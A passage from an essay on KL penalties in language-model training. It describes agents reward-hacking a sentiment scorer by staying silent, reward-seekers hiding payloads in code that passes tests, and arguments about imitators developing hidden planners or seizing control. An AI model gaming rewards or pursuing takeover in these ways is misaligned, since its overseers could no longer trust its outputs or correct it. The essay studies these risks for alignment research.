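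### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral model wrote the student's. A third model, DistilBERT, scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The original Mixtral model also served as the reference for the KL limit.

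The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, as developers normally do, and had the same problem that designers would have with Armstrong's μ. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. If they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during the first half of training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

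The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and DistilBERT gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the agents' budget because the original model assigned them low probability. After that, the original model also continued the pattern of silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The 20-nat agents even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for this, and they were silent less reliably, although they used nearly all of it trying.

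GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent v. original model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. original model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

The margins of error are between about two and five percentage points, so more optimisation clearly made the conversations worse and simpler.

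The researchers also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the budget, which halved the KL allowance per token. The 10-nat agents departed from the original model by staying silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents did so more often. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence, not the amount per token.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it may be wrong about the training data, because online worksheets and badly copied web pages could contain many dialogues with blank lines. The model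 would then be right about web pages but still a poor guide to how teachers behave.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows convincingly that an agent can take a penalty once to move an imitator into a strange pattern and then stay there with little further penalty. But Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and a rude teacher is far from a catastrophe. The experiment also did not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are themselves simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

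A commenter on the LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly thought the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the English natural without doing much to restrain long-term plans. On this view, a model could still cheat its reward, but would do so in "long beautiful paragraphs".

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper also weighs many hypotheses about the human, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human what to do.

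Suppose an adviser can recommend buying, selling or waiting, and two hypotheses remain:

| | Buy | Sell | Wait | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The cautious imitator never waits on its own, because under one plausible hypothesis, the human never would. If the true description of the human is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator cannot give any action a higher probability than the human does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the human, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the human. Ordinary imitation could not guarantee this.

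The parameter α (alpha) controls how many hypotheses the imitator considers. A smaller α includes more of them, which makes the true one more likely to be included but also makes the imitator ask more questions. The chance of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all steps has a finite expected value.

The 2021 paper tested the design on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Requests came in about three-eighths of the 32,768 time steps, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of requests. Clients would leave once the recommendations clearly did not follow their tastes, but none left in 20 runs.

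The paper's formal limit on bad events is much weaker than this result suggests. It guarantees that an event unlikely enough under the human remains unlikely under the imitator, but it contains the factor α⁻³, which is 10⁴² with the α used in the test. By my calculation, the limit would be uninformative unless the human's chance of causing the event was below one in 10 to the power of 40 trillion. The 2024 remedy avoids this problem because it relies only on the imitator never overestimating the human.

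The remedy requires the true description of the human to be among the hypotheses, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes as often unrealistic. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Several separately trained models could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe the remedy as a theoretical alternative in the version of their paper presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

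The third difficulty is that someone must be available to answer. In Armstrong's scheme, a request for help from the box would reveal that the AI was on, so all the questions would have to come before the final run. The human might also not know the answer. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Someone might reward an AI for curing malaria even if that person would never plausibly take the same steps. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection and expect their approach to allow only moderately superhuman abilities.

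### The case that pure imitation is safe

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an imitator is probably safe as long as nobody trains it to seek reward. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and better training should make such an obvious error less likely.

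They answer six arguments to the contrary. Three of them imagine a planner developing inside the imitator:

- A good predictor has to decide what to think about, so it might contain a part that pursues accurate predictions and seizes the world's resources to improve them. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation of the next prediction. It would have no reason to adopt a more complicated picture in which those choices affect the world.
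- To imitate people who make plans, the AI must be able to plan. But the plan is then only data inside the program. Working out which emails a person would send in order to buy computers does not send the emails.
- A hidden planner might imitate humans during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that all the planner does during training is let the imitation through, which a constant "yes" would do just as well. Training should therefore wear the planner away. They admit that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

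The other three arguments are about ways the imitator might learn the wrong explanation of its data. It might conclude that simulated beings are broadcasting the data to influence our world with a well-timed mistake. Cohen and Hutter think an explanation without the beings would always be simpler. The imitator might also conclude that it is in a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's text wouldn't contain a working plan.

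The last argument is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that human data are full of evidence against perfect planning, and that a rule which applied only in special situations would be cumbersome. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which depends on such rules but needs them to have only a tiny weight. The danger comes from combining a reward with an imperfect imitation. An imitator that gave a harmful response one chance in a billion would almost never write it, but a reward-seeker could write it half the time while diverging from the imitator by fewer than 10 nats.

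Cohen and Hutter's case is good but leaves gaps. Nobody knows how people would behave with power that no one has ever had, so a faithful imitator given such power might not be safe. An accurate imitator would also copy ordinary human crimes. Cohen and Hutter claim only that extinction is unlikely, and they say that AI trained to plan over the long term needs much stricter rules. Most language models in use today have had some training for reward, so they do not fit the paper's definition of a pure imitator.

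### Training without a penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the most advanced language models had a KL penalty towards a predictive model. By 2026, several major training methods no longer used one. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, says the model's developers removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the developers of the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

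One reason is that the rewards have changed. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether the answer is right, so there is no learned model of human preferences to exploit. Lambert says these rewards are much less prone to the problem the penalty was meant to solve. Such rewards help if the check covers everything people care about, but a program can pass its tests and still contain a payload.

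Developers also remove the penalty because it makes learning slower or less effective. *Tmax* (2026) describes how to train models to operate a computer through text commands. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version had none. *VIMPO* (2026) warns that a fixed reference may hold a model back later in training, when further improvement requires moving away from it. It suggests updating the reference from time to time. But if the new reference has already learned to seek reward, it is no longer even an approximate stand-in for a human.

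Some evidence favors using the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on AI that operates apps and websites, compared training with and without a small penalty. Without it, the models' choices quickly became much less varied, and their scores on recorded tasks predicted their performance on live ones less well. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when rewards were rare, a common training method got worse over time without a KL term. But that term compared the policy with its own recent version, because the experiment had no human-trained reference. Both results are about stable training and do not show that the penalty prevents harm.

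Many newer methods also limit how far the policy moves from its own recent version. GLM-5's developers ignore tokens whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the system that generates responses and the system that learns from them. This prevents numerical errors from ruining training, but it doesn't limit the total change. If each update raised an action's probability by 28%, an action that began at one in a billion would reach about one in two after 81 updates. In practice, the policy would have to try such a rare action before a reward could reinforce it, which gives some protection at the start.

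Reinforcement learning may also keep a model near the original without a penalty. Lambert cites research which found that, among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those with a low KL divergence from the original model. This tendency doesn't limit the divergence, and Theorem 1 shows that a policy with a low divergence can still be strange.

Another approach, from *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), weakens the penalty on tokens where the reference, the original model, has low confidence, so that the policy can explore there. In the paper's test, this did slightly better than the standard penalty over a wide range of settings. It is almost the reverse of the cautious imitator, which stops and asks when its hypotheses disagree. A learner has most to gain from trying something new when the reference is uncertain, but that is also when a learned reference is least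 informative about what a human would do.

Other researchers apply caution to the reward instead. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a reward model against a procedure that samples several responses and picks the one with the highest score. The reward model learns to give the picked responses lower scores while still fitting the human preferences in its data. When they used it to choose summaries of online posts, the share that beat a human-written summary rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. With this reward model, they could train a policy without a KL penalty, and the policy performed well despite moving far from the original data.

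Too much pessimism can make a policy too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore consider a range of possible errors in the reward and minimise the policy's worst-case regret. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same error. When they measured quality with a reward that the policy did not train on, their method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods and 0.79 for one that maximised the worst-case reward.

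These methods address a real cause of the problem, since a perfect reward would have no errors to exploit. But they protect only against errors covered by their data or their assumed range of errors. Armstrong wanted a human reference because it could exclude a strange plan even if no one had judged plans of that kind.

### Machine-written text in the reference

A model trained on human writing represents what a human would have written only if humans wrote its training data. *GLM-5* reports that its developers filtered documents to exclude AI-generated text for part of the first stage of training. In later stages, they added synthetic material, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They also used earlier models to produce examples and kept the successful ones.

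According to the same report, training only on model-written responses tends to produce a recognisable style, often wordy and formulaic. The developers therefore added responses by human experts as a standard for style and quality. These responses can make the model's writing sound more human, but they don't show how often a person would recommend a fraud or hide a payload in code.

A small amount of machine text in the training data can greatly change how often a learned model produces rare behaviour. Suppose humans write a certain dangerous response once in a billion times, while older AI systems write it once in 1,000. If those systems produced 10% of the relevant training text, a model that learned the mixture perfectly would write the response about once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence from always writing it would fall from 20.7 nats to 9.2. Under Armstrong's penalty, the response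 would look 100,000 times less surprising than it should.

The older systems may have learned the response because it earned a reward. Once their text enters the training data, the response counts as ordinary behaviour under the next reference, so a penalty discourages it less in the second system than it would have in the first. Filtering can slow this down, but the filter has to distinguish machine writing from human writing, as Christiano's evaluator must, and this becomes harder as machines get better at imitation.
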